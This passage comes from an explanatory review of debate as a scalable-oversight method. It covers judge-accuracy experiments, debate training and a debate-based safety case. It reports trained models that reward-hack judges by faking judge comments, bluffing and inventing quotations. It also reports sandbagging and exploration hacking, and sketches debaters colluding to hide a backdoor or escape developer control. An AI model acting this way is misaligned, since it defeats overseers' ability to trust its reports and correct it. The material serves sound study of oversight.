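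After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time, no better than tossing a coin between the two answers. When the two models wrote their arguments without seeing each other's, the judges were right 57.0% of the time, and they did better than with debate in eight of the twelve combinations of judge, question set and debaters. With a third method, which let the models look for the source of their disagreement and change their answers, the judges were right 62.1% of the time. A judge who always sided with the stronger model of each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, more often than the judges were with any of these methods.

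The judge also had little to decide under the third method. The models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. If both models had agreed on a wrong answer to mislead it, it would nearly always have accepted that answer.

### People and AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues compared human and AI judges directly in October 2026. They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair, in three turns of up to 100 words. The human judges, recruited online, made 507 decisions, and each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

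About half of the judges began with a false general belief that made the false statement more plausible. For instance, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to believe that American policy in the 1970s concerned only exploratory research.

Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Their accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The dishonest debater still won 42% of the debates, far more than in the experiments with hidden stories.

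The experiment is better evidence that debate improved on the judges' first guesses than that it beat consultancy. Judges in the debate group happened to start below 50%, which left them more room to improve, and they finished only nine points ahead of the consultancy group. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, which gives a rough 95% interval of −6 to +24 points for the difference.

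Another group read a debate about one aspect of a topic and then answered a question about a different aspect. They were right 58.4% of the time (95% interval 49% to 67%). This was similar to the result for ordinary debates, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that corrected beliefs carry over to related questions. But the interval for the difference between the two groups is −15.0 to +13.3 points, so a substantial loss of accuracy is also possible.

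The AI judges, which were weaker than Opus 4.5 on standard tests, changed less consistently:

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Liar's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 21.1% |
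| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | 52.5% |

Among the AI judges, only GPT-5.2's improvement and Gemma-3-4B's decline are statistically significant. People improved and most of the models did not, which is the finding in the paper's title. Yet the dishonest debater still persuaded human judges more than four times as often as it persuaded GPT-5.2. The models probably knew many of the facts from training, so they had less to learn from the debate and were harder to fool.

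Carro and colleagues therefore suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information they lack. That would explain why AI judges benefited from debates about stories hidden from them.

To bring the AI judges' initial accuracy closer to 50%, the team also instructed them to hold a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%, but changed that of the other three large models by less than two percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's answers moved further toward whichever belief it was assigned. When that belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. The model may have been following instructions rather than resisting the arguments, since the judges were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons.

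### Mistakes that a liar could aim for

A dishonest debater that wins 30% of the time may have a 30% chance on every question, because judges sometimes misread an argument. Or it may always win on three subjects out of ten, because judges share a misconception about each of them. In the second case, a debater that could steer the discussion towards one of those subjects would win every time.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined the second case in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking," the exploitation of a judge's systematic errors. They studied recursive debates, which narrow the dispute round by round, like the one about primes in which a liar could exploit the judge's belief that 15 was prime. Carro and colleagues report that the paper shows such errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues that a varied jury might reduce the risk. UK AISI's *dodging systematic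 human errors in scalable oversight* also treats systematic human error as a weakness of debate, and UK AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* traces it to causes such as prior beliefs, limited attention and moral blind spots.

A jury is more reliable than a single judge only if its members make different mistakes.

Using their own data, Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people and gave confident judges more weight. Accuracy under this method rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = 0.028). Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy.

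Panels of AI judges did worse. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge who was alone in having the right answer gave it up during discussion 25.8% of the time, while a judge who was alone in having the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time. Discussion among seven varied judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, but discussion among seven copies of the same model lowered it slightly. The varied judges differed in both underlying model and assigned personality, so either could explain the difference. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly improve results under any of the rules.

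None of the debaters in the experiments from 2025 and 2026 searched for weaknesses like these. In Carro and colleagues' study, the liar had to defend one false statement that the researchers had written. It had no information about the judge's beliefs and could not learn from earlier debates which arguments had worked. The researchers acknowledge that their results therefore describe average rather than worst-case performance.

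The debaters in the 2023 experiment had more reason to look for a winning dishonest strategy, since they competed on leaderboards and learned the judge's verdict after each debate. But there were only 19 participants, and the experiment lasted seven months. The liar searched systematically only in the digit game, where a program tried every false answer against the judge it had to fool.

The best liar would therefore win at least as often as the liars tested, given the same judge and opponent and apart from chance variation in the sample. In Carro and colleagues' debates, models with no practice won 42% of the time when arguing for a false statement. The liars' 16% win rate in the debates about hidden stories could rise if they improved, or fall if honest debaters stopped missing evidence.

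## Experiments that train models to win debates

The liars in those experiments argued with the skills they already had, but a debater in training also learns from its results. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored above average. When the score comes from a debate judge, training reinforces whatever persuades that judge, so a lie scores as well as a proof if the judge finds it equally convincing.

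Suppose Alice writes eight solutions to a math problem, all wrong. The judge rejects seven. The eighth includes the sentence "The judge has verified this answer," and the judge accepts it. The average reward is 1/8, so this solution scored 7/8 above average, and training makes similar solutions more likely. Training can reinforce this trick without Alice planning it, but only after she has written the sentence once by chance. A trick that appears once in a million attempts has only about a 5% chance of appearing in a run of 50,000 attempts.

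Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well, and it happens easily when a single model trains against an AI judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained this way learned to write misleading answers that also fooled other judges. A debate adds an opponent that can expose misleading answers, but the opponent is also learning to persuade the judge.

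### Self-play on hidden stories, 2024

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters can make a judge more accurate. According to the paper, an earlier attempt by Anthropic (2023) produced no significant improvement.

The experiment used reading-comprehension questions about stories that the judge could not see. Two copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, each wrote two speeches. One copy defended the right answer, and the other defended the wrong answer that readers had found most tempting. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that the team had trained on verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without this training, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although the consultant was right only half the time. A judge that agreed even more often had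 affected an earlier comparison. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the speaker recalls that this judge agreed with the consultant about 90% of the time.

The debaters first learned to imitate existing transcripts. They then wrote pairs of speeches for the same side of the same debate, and the team estimated how confident the judge would end up in that side after each speech. Training taught the debaters to prefer the speech with the higher estimate, more strongly when the difference was larger. If the two speeches lead to confidences r₀ and r₁, the target probability of preferring the first is 1/(1 + e^(−γ(r₀ − r₁))), where γ is a constant. With γ = 10, confidences of 80% and 60% give a target of 88%, while 61% and 60% give only 52%.

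After this training, the judge was right four percentage points more often (p < 10⁻⁶). Training consultants to persuade the same judge produced no such improvement. Arnesen and colleagues also let the judge read two consultants side by side, one for each answer. This closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from showing the judge both sides, which helped even when neither side replied to the other. The judge still did not become more accurate as these consultants became more persuasive.

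The experiment did search for persuasive lies, because half of the speeches defended wrong answers and training rewarded the most persuasive of them. The honest speeches improved slightly more than the dishonest ones, so the dishonest debaters' win rate fell by the same four points. But a debater assigned a wrong answer can only learn to lie better or worse, so researchers have to let a model choose its answer to find out whether training makes it stop lying.

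### A critic that learned to fool the judge

Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. The debaters were two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B. One, called Alice, proposed a solution to a competition problem, and the other, called Bob, criticised it. In a longer version, Alice then replied and Bob had the last word. The judge, the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, decided whether Alice's solution was valid. Alice gained if the judge accepted it, and Bob gained if the judge did not. A run of 100 training steps, with 512 debates in each, cost about $250.

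Alice became more accurate on problems not used in training, improving more than a model trained with the judge alone but less than one trained on the true answers. When Wells and colleagues used a judge as strong as the debaters, all the methods gave similar results, probably because this judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start. Each curve came from a single run, and the team had put more effort into the instructions for debate than into those for the single model.

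Meanwhile, the judge got worse, and after about 50 steps of the longer debates it was rejecting far more correct solutions than before. Bob had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotional language, for example by calling it incomplete and insufficient as a proof. In the longer debates, he first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it incorrect in his final turn, when Alice could no longer answer. Bob learned the same kind of attack against the stronger judge, but more slowly.

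Alice kept improving even though the judge rejected most of what she wrote, because training compares each of her solutions with her other attempts at the same problem. Suppose Bob's attacks reduce the acceptance rate of her correct solutions from 80% to 20%, and that of her wrong ones from 40% to 5%. Alice now usually loses, but a correct solution is still accepted four times as often as a wrong one. She would stop learning only if Bob won every debate, because then all her solutions would get the same reward.

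Bob therefore found a dishonest way to win most debates, even though Alice's answers were improving. Wells and colleagues blamed the rules, which gave Bob nothing for admitting that a solution was correct and always let him speak last.

### Debate compared with training against the judge alone

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained larger models on harder problems. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The debaters were copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67% of the problems by itself. The debaters started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

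Alice wrote a solution, and Bob wrote a critique of at most 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers to measure how training was going, but not to train the debaters.

| Reward during training | Highest accuracy on new problems |
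|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The two-point gain is small, and it comes from only four debate runs and three runs with the judge alone. Kenton and colleagues calculated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but they acknowledge this is overconfident because they counted several attempts at the same problem as independent.

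More importantly, accuracy with the judge alone fell after its peak even as rewards kept rising, while accuracy with debate levelled off and stayed there. This matters because a developer working on a task without known answers could not tell when accuracy had peaked, and so would not know when to stop training.

Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient to track how well the judge distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. The coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 20 of the 30 wrong ones. Its verdicts are right 75% of the time, but the coefficient is only 0.34 because the judge accepts most of the wrong solutions. The coefficient fell steadily when Alice trained with the judge alone, but stayed stable for much longer in debate.

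When Alice trained without an opponent, she began adding fake comments from the judge or Bob to her solutions. These appeared in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. She also claimed authority, skipped steps and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In the debates, Alice still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but she did not develop the other tricks.

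One trick of this kind can work on thousands of problems, whereas each problem may need its own mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, a model rewarded for true answers received much less reward on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for a model rewarded by the judge. They conclude that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning to solve problems does. This makes dishonest strategies easier to find, since every problem in the training set is another chance to discover one that works on all of them.

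Bob's instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but by the end he rarely conceded. One run with more combative instructions produced the same behaviour, since in both cases Bob got a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Some of his criticisms were about steps that Alice really had skipped. Others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, and these won him a few votes but seldom a majority.

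In preliminary runs without the 150-word limit, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, add that Alice's accuracy collapsed, as one would expect if correct and wrong solutions earned her nearly the same reward. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless the rules restrict the players. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error, so the limit may also stop Bob from winning some debates honestly.

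Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a highly motivated defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. They do not mind if Bob lies, as long as his attacks make Alice's answers more reliable, because developers would keep only her first answer after training. They were less happy that he used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge must reject Alice's solution because of some "catastrophic" flaw.

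**A weaker judge.** Kenton and colleagues also stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. Bob then bluffed constantly, inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely saying that she had misread the question, and easily swayed the judge. When Alice could reply, the judge's verdicts stayed more reliable, and her accuracy nearly matched what she had reached with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies weren't a model of honest argument either, since they used capitals and accusations of her own.

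To test whether Bob could have learned to be more helpful, Kenton and colleagues trained him separately on solutions from a fixed Alice, using the true answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict, he improved only slowly. Learning to identify correct solutions was apparently easier for Bob than learning to persuade this judge.

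The learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, was a quarter as large in debate as with the judge alone, and only half of each debate batch trained Alice's solutions. Some of the delay in reward hacking could therefore come from slower learning instead of from Bob. However, accuracy levelled off after about 40% of the run and did not fall in the remaining 60%.

Kenton and colleagues also had versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training play each other. Later versions usually beat earlier ones until about 40% of the way through training. After that, neither player clearly improved, and the results did not show the cycles that Irving and colleagues had feared in 2018. So training had probably stopped producing better strategies, at least with these models, rules and training method.

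### Prover-estimator training that barely changed the models

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models under a version of prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims and looks for mistakes in the probabilities that Bob, the estimator, gives them. Their abstract describes agents that "exploit estimator weaknesses" or settle into uninformative behaviour, but the results give much stronger support for the uninformative behaviour than for the exploitation.

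Both debaters started as copies of Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models in common use. They debated questions about long stories, and two stronger models, GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, judged whether the subclaims were true. Training lasted up to 100 rounds. Bob learned in every round and Alice in every fifth, so she had at most 20 updates. Her reward depended on exposing Bob's mistakes and on reaching the right final answer.

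Bob was trained to minimise the Brier score, the squared difference between his probability and the truth, whereas under the published rules he loses whatever Alice gains. If he says 90%, he scores 0.01 if the subclaim is true and 0.81 if it is false. Always saying 50% would score 0.25. In principle this rewards accurate estimates, but it removes his direct incentive to beat Alice.

Neither debater learned much. Bob's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear trend, and Alice's reward was mostly negative. A measure of how far Alice had moved from the original model barely changed. Guan and Hou remark that an Alice that never learned would probably have behaved much the same. They also tried models with three and eight billion parameters. Training the larger one for 120 rounds took four days and did not help.

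A debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. Alice's first subclaim did not represent the main claim, and her second was not directly related to the first. Bob gave probabilities near 50% throughout, although he could read the story. If the subclaims have little to do with the question, rewarding Alice for finding Bob's errors teaches her little about answering the question.

Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models learn from gradual updates, not merely to a lack of scale. Their evidence cannot separate these explanations, and they also list the small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. They did not test arguments with deliberately hidden flaws. The experiment gives good reason to expect practical difficulties with prover-estimator debate, but it provides almost no evidence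 about whether a capable liar could win.

### How hard each experiment searched

| Experiment | Extent of the search | Dishonest strategy that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Arnesen and colleagues | Several rounds of training on pairs of speeches | Wrong answers still won some debates, but fewer after training |
| Wells and colleagues | About 51,000 debates in 100 steps | Harsh attacks on correct solutions |
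| Kenton and colleagues, judge alone | A full run, well past peak accuracy | Impersonating the judge |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate without word limits | Preliminary runs | Very long critiques, which won almost every debate |
| Kenton and colleagues, debate with word limits | A full run, 60% of it after accuracy had levelled off | None that won reliably; quibbles won a few votes |
| Guan and Hou | At most 20 updates of the smallest prover | None seen, but the prover barely changed |

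The last two rows both show little success for liars, but for very different reasons. In Kenton and colleagues' debates, both players improved substantially before levelling off, and the same training method produced an effective trick when Alice had no opponent. In Guan and Hou's experiment, training produced no good strategies, honest or dishonest. The comparison is rough because Kenton and colleagues give the length of training only as percentages of a run.

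The experiments by Wells and colleagues and by Kenton and colleagues also agree more than their headline results do. In both, Bob learned to hack the judge when he could write enough. Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were harder for the debaters, whereas Wells and colleagues' model could solve most of its problems until the team restricted how long it could reason. That may have contributed to the difference in headline results, but so may the word limit.

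A search for winning arguments can also leave the models unchanged and select from what they already write, which takes fewer resources than training. The research group Arcadia Alignment had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 criticisms of each solution and 20 replies to each criticism. A weaker model scored the results as the judge, and the team calculated what would happen if each player chose the best of several attempts. On programming problems, when solutions were chosen by the judge's score alone, Alice, the player who proposes them, won more often but was right less often. Adding a critic reduced this problem, but giving the critic a choice of criticisms made no significant difference to Alice's accuracy.

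In preliminary runs, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues found that a critic that did not learn gave results no better than having no critic. They consider it essential to train Bob together with Alice. Both findings may be right, because selecting the best of 50 solutions can find an argument that beats the judge on one problem but, unlike training, cannot carry a trick from one problem to the next. Arcadia Alignment also suggests that training the critic may matter only once Alice has learned to beat a fixed one.

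### Giving up one lie and finding another

A debater may be honest at the end of training because it tried lying and lost, or because it never tried the lie that would have won. The final answers look the same in both cases, but experiments that start with a lying model can at least show that training removes some lies.

Brown, Kirch and colleagues first taught Qwen3-30B to give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, with convincing reasoning and no sign that the errors were deliberate. Copies of the model then debated for 256 training steps of 128 debates each, judged by either another AI model or a program that checked the true answer. On most subjects, accuracy recovered towards the original model's level, but it recovered much more slowly on health questions, where the debaters had instructions to keep answering wrongly.

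In a milder test, Kenton and colleagues simply told Alice to give a wrong final answer. At first Alice obeyed, often clumsily, jumping to conclusions that its own calculations did not support and once writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." Later in training, after these lies had failed, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, and its accuracy peaked at about the same level as without the instruction.

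But Alice also stopped giving deliberately wrong answers when she had no opponent. With the weakened judge, this took about 20% of the training run. Her accuracy rose, and then she began to hack the judge with a different lie that worked. Before the hacking began, a researcher might have concluded that training had made her honest, but she had stopped only because the wrong answers did not work.

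Bob, by contrast, kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training when Kenton and colleagues instructed it to mislead the weakened judge, because the judge kept accepting these claims. Alice's accuracy still improved.

The rewards help explain why Bob was the more persistent liar. A correct solution earns Alice as much as a wrong one that fools the judge, so once she can solve a problem she has little reason to lie. Bob earns more only when the judge rejects Alice's solution. If it is correct, he can win only by misleading the judge, and he gets more practice at this as Alice improves.

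Prover-verifier games give the proposer the same kind of incentive. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), a model in the "sneaky" role earns its reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing, while the verifier trains to catch them. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) also gives the sneaky model the true answer, so it does not have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid. Rewarding convincing wrong solutions is a much more direct way to search for successful lies than letting Alice choose her answer, but it requires knowing which answers are wrong. None of the 2026 debate experiments trained Alice this way.

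## How much a failed search for a dishonest win tells us about honesty

Two of the training experiments found no dishonest strategy that won reliably, one after a full training run and the other after training that had barely changed the models. The first result is stronger evidence that no such strategy exists, because the search was more thorough. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how large the difference can be.

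### Ten challenges that expose no lie

Suppose Alice gives an answer that the judge considers equally likely to be true or false. Bob challenges it ten times and never exposes a lie. The judge has to compare how likely this would be if the answer were true with how likely it would be if the answer were false:

odds after the search = odds before the search × (chance of finding nothing if the answer is true ÷ chance of finding nothing if it is false)

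Assume that a true answer survives every challenge, so the chance of finding no lie is 1. If the answer is false, that chance depends on the argument. In Li and colleagues' protocol with random checks, Bob may have a 1/4 chance of catching a lie each time. If so, the chance that he misses it ten times in a row is (3/4)^10, or 5.6%. Ten failed attempts would then raise the odds that the answer is true from 1:1 to about 18:1, and the judge's belief in it from 50% to 95%.

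Now suppose that Alice's argument has a million steps and that exactly one of them is flawed if her answer is false. Bob checks ten steps at random. If there is a flaw, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding it, so he will almost certainly find nothing whether her answer is true or false. The judge's belief therefore stays at about 50%. Bob would have to check about 947,000 steps without finding a flaw to raise it to 95%.

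Debates with several rounds can fall between these cases. With three rounds and a 1/64 chance of catching the lie in each debate, ten debates without a catch raise the judge's belief to only 54%, and reaching 95% takes 187 debates.

The judge's starting belief also matters. If the judge had given the answer only a 10% chance of being correct, ten failed challenges, each with a 1/4 chance of finding a flaw if there was one, would raise this to 66%. Negation as failure is the extreme case, in which the search would certainly have found whatever was there.

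Multiplying ten 3/4 chances of missing the lie is valid only if one miss does not make Bob more likely to miss it again. Suppose that one false answer in ten rests on a misconception the judge shares, which no challenge can expose. The chance of missing a lie ten times is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.056, or 15%, and the judge's belief should rise only to 87%. No number of further challenges could raise it above 91%.

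AI judges may well have blind spots of this kind. Brown and colleagues trained a critic against artificial judges that overlooked some of its mistakes at random, and against real AI judges that overlooked mistakes about as often. The critic learned slightly less from the real judges. This may be because a real judge overlooks mistakes on the same questions every time, though they did not test this explanation.

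If the judge wrongly rejects a true answer in 5% of challenges, only 60% of true answers survive all ten. Surviving all ten then raises the judge's belief in an answer to 91%, instead of the 95% it would reach if the judge never rejected true answers. These mistakes also weaken the evidence from a loss, so losing a single challenge lowers belief in the answer from 50% to 17% rather than to zero.

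### Why a search can miss a lie that wins

The same formula applies when researchers search for a dishonest strategy that wins debates in general. To use it, they need to know how likely their search was to find such a strategy if one exists, and nobody can calculate this for debates in ordinary language.

The search may have had too little computing power. Bob may be unable to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, and a training run may end before Alice writes a winning lie.

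The training may also have been too narrow. In a companion post to their experiments, Brown and colleagues list five things that have to happen before training removes an unwanted behaviour, such as lying about medicine:

1. The training includes questions on which the debater would lie.
2. On some of these questions, the debater gives an honest answer or lies badly.
3. This changes its reward.
4. The learning algorithm turns the change in reward into a change in the model.
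5. The change carries over to other questions.

The lie survives if any of these fails, and ordinary flaws in training can cause such a failure without any plan by the debater. In Brown and colleagues' debates, for example, accuracy recovered slowly on health questions even though the debaters lied clumsily and the judges penalised them. Only about 14% of the training questions concerned health, and what the models learned from other subjects no longer carried over. When half of the questions concerned health, accuracy recovered at the same rate on health as on everything else.

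Finally, a debater may hold back on purpose. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) defines this as strategically changing what one tries during training to influence the result. It shows that models taught to do this can resist reinforcement learning, although simple forms are detectable. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* describes a debate in which Bob could find the argument that refutes Alice but avoids making it, so the judge accepts a wrong answer.

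Training may not correct this. If Bob never mentions the flaw in his eight attempts and loses each time, every attempt earns the same reward and there is nothing to reinforce. These debates look the same to the developers as debates about an answer with no flaw.

### Exploration guarantees

An exploration guarantee is evidence that the debaters are not giving up a high reward by leaving some strategy untried. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, list six early ideas for obtaining one:

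- Train another model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring.
- Have a trusted model write many arguments, and compare the best of them with the debater's own.
- Keep training Bob while Alice stays fixed, and see whether her reward falls.
- Teach some models to hold back, and study which countermeasures work on them.
- Use the network's internal workings to explain why training settled where it did.
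- Look for signs in the model's weights that some further training data would have an unusually large effect on its reward.

Suppose Bob wins 40% of his debates. A trusted model writes 100 criticisms of each solution Bob faced, and the best ones win 55% of the time. Bob has been missing out on reward, because he could not or would not write such criticisms. If the best ones win only 38%, we learn little, since the trusted model may be less capable than Bob. Training Bob further against a fixed Alice could reveal attacks he had not yet tried, but if he is holding back, he may continue to do so.

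Redwood Research's *Notes on countermeasures for exploration hacking (aka sandbagging)* suggests inserting flaws by hand and training debaters to point them out. A debater that learns to mention one flaw it was hiding may become more likely to mention others. The post also suggests training several different models on the best argument that any of them finds, so that a flaw stays hidden only if every model hides it.

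Earlier experiments on models trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password give these ideas some support. Examples of good work usually restored the hidden ability, even on somewhat different tasks. Reinforcement learning also restored it, but more slowly than expected if each correction led to many others. The models probably did not understand that they were holding back, so a model that held back deliberately might respond differently.

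Planted flaws can also give a rough number to use in Bayes' rule. If the debaters find 16 out of 20 planted flaws, they have about an 80% chance of finding a flaw of that kind. Finding none in a new argument then raises the probability that it has no such flaw from, say, 50% to 83%. The estimate may not hold for flaws that no person could have thought of, because Bob might recognise that nobody could have planted such a flaw and keep quiet about it, even though the judge would have understood his explanation.

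Buhl and colleagues point out that more exploration is useful only if the judge is reliable. If the judge rewards a trick, a more thorough search will just find the trick sooner.

In the comments on UK AISI's online version of the paper, a critic argues that a complete exploration guarantee would be nearly as hard to achieve as alignment itself. Suppose a model knows a password of 20 random letters, which the judge could check. A complete guarantee would have to make the model reveal it, even though random attempts would never find it among about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. The critic thinks developers can handle easier cases, but expects debaters to keep improving for as long as they train. If so, developers could never use a levelling off in performance to conclude that the debaters play well enough, and would need some other sign.

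### The four claims of the debate safety case

Buhl and colleagues use exploration guarantees as part of a larger argument that a particular AI system would be safe. The system is slightly better than people at AI research and works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for perhaps 12 hours on something that would take a person one or two weeks. It returns a kind of research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger is that the system sabotages the research, for instance by inventing results. The argument makes four claims:

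1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium.
2. At any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the system is in use.
4. Mistakes at that rate cannot cause unacceptable harm.

A failed search for a better strategy mainly supports the claim that the debaters are close to equilibrium, where neither could gain by switching strategies. However, rewards that level off suggest only a local equilibrium, where no small change helps, while the claim requires a global one, where no change of any size helps.

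To show this, developers would need a proof that debaters of realistic size can reach such an equilibrium, reasons to think that ordinary training finds it, and an exploration guarantee. The evidence that ordinary training finds it is weak. Computers can quickly solve leader-follower games if all the strategies fit in a table, but a debate's strategies do not fit in one. Buhl and colleagues call the lack of robust exploration guarantees a major gap.

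**Few mistakes at equilibrium.** An unbeatable strategy can still be dishonest. In the debate about primes, the wrong answer, "seven", was the winning one because the judge believed that 15 was prime. A search for a better strategy than defending seven would fail because none exists. A failed search directly supports the second claim, that there are few mistakes at equilibrium, only where researchers know the right answers and can confirm that wrong ones keep losing.

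For other questions, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary procedure that lists every possible argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge the end of each line. Developers would have to show that debate gives nearly the same answers as this procedure, and that the procedure is usually right. Obfuscated arguments could make the answers differ, because the procedure would expose a flaw that the debaters cannot find. The proof about prover-estimator debate addresses this problem for stable arguments.

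The procedure might also be wrong. An experienced researcher may know that a project is promising without being able to justify it step by step. A debater might change the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the iceberg debate, and prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to expose this.

People's judgements may also be biased in ways that debaters can exploit. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring this with trial debates on questions whose answers are known, although results from mathematics may not carry over to other subjects. A simulated judge must also decide as people would. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate but did not help most of the AI judges they tested, which is a reason for caution. Even a reliable judge would not complete the safety case. Elasky and colleagues, who tested only the judge's verdicts, note that the case also depends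 on assumptions about exploration and whether training converges.

The safety case relies on continued debate training to keep the system from drifting during use. Developers would have to show that the updates come often enough and reach every copy of the system. A failed search for a dishonest win before deployment cannot show this.

**Tolerable harm.** Suppose one bad decision does at most ρ of damage and the system makes k decisions between updates. It can then do up to ρk of damage before training has a chance to correct it. If ρ is £1,000 and k is 50, that is £50,000. Buhl and colleagues call a setting low-stakes if this amount is small compared with everything at stake. Over T decisions, they suggest that the total loss could be bounded by a constant times

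ρk√T + ρεT

where ε is the error rate at equilibrium. The first part is the cost of learning, which grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The second part comes from the mistakes that remain at equilibrium. With an error rate of 1%, 10,000 decisions include about 100 of them.

The safety case assumes the system chooses these mistakes to do as much harm as possible. Suppose each 12-hour run involves 1,000 actions, an average of 1% are bad, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If the bad actions occurred at random, fewer than one run in a million would contain 30. But a system that behaved perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth would also have an average error rate of 1%. Developers therefore need updates during each run, as well as evidence that the system cannot coordinate its mistakes across runs.

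As a further check, the developers would hold several debates about the finished paper and use it only if it passed all of them. This check resembles the calculation with ten challenges and has the same weakness, because debaters copied from one model might all miss the same lie.

In the comments on UK AISI's version, a co-author calls the claim about tolerable harm the weakest part of the case. The system might persuade people to abandon the precautions, or interfere with its own continued training. Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge that the argument as a whole was not strong with 2025 techniques.

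### Debaters with something else to gain

An equilibrium depends on what the players want, and the safety case counts only the reward from the judge. Another commenter on UK AISI's version objects that a debater that understands its situation is playing a larger game against the developers, and may value escaping their control more than any reward in the debate. The two debaters might then cooperate to deceive the judge, or the judge might join them in deceiving the developers. The commenter compares the debaters to two prisoners whom a dictator forces to debate in front of a third, and expects that some prisoners would conspire to escape.

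Suppose Alice has written a program with a hidden back door, and Bob would earn one point in the debate by exposing it. If he hopes to use the back door later and values that at five points, he is better off staying silent. Researchers looking for dishonest strategies that earn more points in the debate would overlook Bob's silence, because it earns fewer.

The best reply, from one of the paper's authors, is that Bob loses a point by staying silent, so another strategy would have earned him more. If developers could verify that the debaters had no significant reward left to gain, they would have evidence against this kind of collusion without needing to know what Bob wants or why he kept quiet.

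This is an advantage over trying to detect bad intentions, but the reply relies on an exploration guarantee that nobody yet has. It also fails if the judge could not recognise the back door even after Bob explained it, because Bob then loses nothing by staying silent. If the judge is part of the conspiracy, the rewards are unreliable. The author imagines that the judge could be much less capable than the debaters, and so perhaps unable to hold back strategically.

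### Correct arguments that serve another aim

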